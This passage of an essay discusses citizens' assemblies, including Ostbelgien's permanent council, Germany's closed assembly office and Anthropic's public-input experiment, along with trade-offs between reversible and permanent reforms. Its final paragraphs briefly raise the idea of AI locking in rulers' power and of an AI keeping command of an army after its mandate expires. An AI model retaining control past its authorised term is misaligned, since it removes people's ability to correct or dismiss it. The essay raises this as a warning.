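Organisers can influence an assembly by choosing which experts it hears. The French convention relied heavily on technical and legal experts, and *Deliberating on Climate Action* observes that the convention's strong emphasis on consensus left little room for dissent. The Living Library's *"Co-construction" in deliberative democracy* summarises research that found this approach produced agreement inside the convention but little support outside it. Letting supporters and opponents each name some of the experts, and letting members call others, would make the selection harder to manipulate.

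### What legal protection adds

Ostbelgien, Belgium's German-speaking region of about 80,000 people, has gone furthest in making assemblies a permanent part of government. Its parliament voted in 2019 to create a Citizens' Council of 24 people, all former members of citizens' panels. The council chooses subjects for new panels and monitors what politicians do with the panels' proposals. Parliament doesn't have to accept the proposals, but it must debate them twice within a year, according to Carnegie UK's *The Ostbelgien Model* (2026).

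Mehr Demokratie's *Citizens' Dialogue in East Belgium with impact* says that parliament adopted 41 recommendations from the first four panels, in full or in modified form. Mehr Demokratie campaigns for more citizen participation, but its examples are specific, such as scholarships that nursing students must repay if they go to work elsewhere. Carnegie UK adds that in 2022 a panel proposed a partial ban on smartphones in schools, a later group wanted a total ban, and one took effect in 2025.

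Parliament has also gained some control over the agenda. *The Ostbelgien Model* (Velghe, Bottin and colleagues, 2025) explains that at least one subject must now come from parliament's bureau, where all the parties are represented. This could make politicians more willing to listen, or let them keep awkward subjects away from the panels. The panels have dealt with ordinary policy, so their record doesn't show that politicians would accept proposals to reduce their own power.

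Germany's national parliament gave its assemblies much weaker protection. The governing parties had promised in their coalition agreement to hold more of them. But *A terrible signal* (2025) reports that in the summer of 2025 the parliament's president, Julia Klöckner, closed the office that organised them. Klöckner argued that assemblies diminish parliament. In reply, *Citizens' Assemblies Strengthen Parliaments* (Löw-Beer, 2025) argues that they can help politicians when a decision is deadlocked. The civil rights group Humanistische Union says the coalition couldn't agree on an assembly to hold, and that the office could return if parliament set up an assembly.

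Other parliaments are still considering such bodies. The European Parliament hosted a discussion of a permanent European assembly in October 2025, announced in European Alternatives' *Democracy in Crisis* (2025). A research paper for Luxembourg's Chamber of Deputies (2026) suggests that a permanent assembly there could have citizen follow-up committees and receive reasoned replies from institutions from the start. In Ireland, a member of parliament from a governing party has called for an assembly on AI (Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens' Assembly on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

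### When a company asks the public

AI companies have even more freedom to ignore the public than governments do. Ovadya and colleagues describe Meta's forums and Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI as promising first steps. In Anthropic's 2023 experiment, about 1,000 Americans used Polis to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, and the company trained a research model to follow them. The next year, Anthropic said it had added one principle from this research, on disability rights, to those guiding its Claude 3 models.

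The public therefore had some influence, but the company decided how much. French voters who disliked what happened to the convention's proposals could at least vote against Macron's party, whereas participants in a company's exercise can't dismiss its directors.

A company could promise to adopt each recommendation or publish its reasons for refusing within 60 days. It could easily abandon that promise if a rival got ahead, so a law would be more reliable. A law modeled on Ostbelgien's duty to reply would be a modest start, since it would leave the final decision with the company but make refusals public.

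### Less time for trial and error

Ostbelgien's council chose the integration of immigrants as a topic in January 2023. Parliament published its response to the panel that November, and discussed a report on putting the recommendations into practice in February 2025 (Mehr Demokratie's *You can never do enough for integration*). Two years is a reasonable pace for social policy, but AI forecasters caught up with a team of professionals in little more than one. If a government needed three rounds of trial and error to find a good way to oversee AI, the systems it had studied might be long out of date by the end.

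Governments could save time by running trials at the same time. If five cities each tried a different method for two years, a country would have five results in two years instead of ten. Several cities should try each method, because a single city might do well for unrelated reasons, such as an unusually able mayor. But some changes can't be tested in a city, such as a treaty with China or a new command system for the army.

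Haste is most dangerous when it leads to lock-in. Most political arrangements that seem permanent are only hard to change. Iceland's 1944 constitution, which Icelanders generally regarded as provisional, has lasted more than 80 years, but parliament could still replace it. AI could make an arrangement much harder to undo. If machines enforced the law and took new instructions only from the present rulers, later generations might be unable to change the arrangement even if nearly all of them wanted to.

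### Reforms that opponents can undo

The case for reversible steps is that reformers are often wrong. Suppose a new system of government has a 60 per cent chance of making a country 10 points better off each year and a 40 per cent chance of making it 10 points worse off. Adopting it permanently would gain 2 points a year on average, or 100 over fifty years. If the country could try it for five years and drop it if it failed, the average gain would be 280 points. The trial would add 10 points on average, and the 60 per cent chance of 45 more good years would add 270.

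But opponents may also repeal a reform that works. In this example, the reversible version is better if a successful reform has more than a one in three chance of surviving the end of the trial. If reformers are 90 per cent sure that their system is better, that threshold rises to almost nine in ten. The surer they are, the more reason they have to make a reform permanent. This is dangerous because people can be very sure and still be wrong, as the majorities in both of Chile's drafting bodies were when they believed they spoke for the country.

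Opponents can easily undo a reform that has little legal protection. In Germany, Klöckner could close the assembly office without a vote in parliament. Ostbelgien's law makes its assemblies compulsory, and they continued after a change of government in 2024. Parliament could still abolish them, but it would have to do so openly. Local adoption also gives some protection. German organisers completed 52 assemblies in 2025, mostly for towns and states, and no single politician could have stopped them all.

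An expiry date can help either side, depending on what happens if nobody acts. If a reform ends automatically, its opponents only have to delay the vote on renewing it, and if it continues automatically, its supporters can do the same. Reformers could avoid both problems by fixing the date of a public vote in advance and letting a body outside the government word the question. New Zealand's experience suggests that a good reform can survive a second vote. In 1993, 54 per cent of its voters chose proportional representation, too few to have passed British Columbia's test. After five elections under the new system, 58 per cent voted in 2011 to keep it.

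An expiry date, like a right to dismiss an AI, is useful only if somebody can enforce it. If a parliament gave an AI command of its army for five years, the army might obey only the AI when the term ended.
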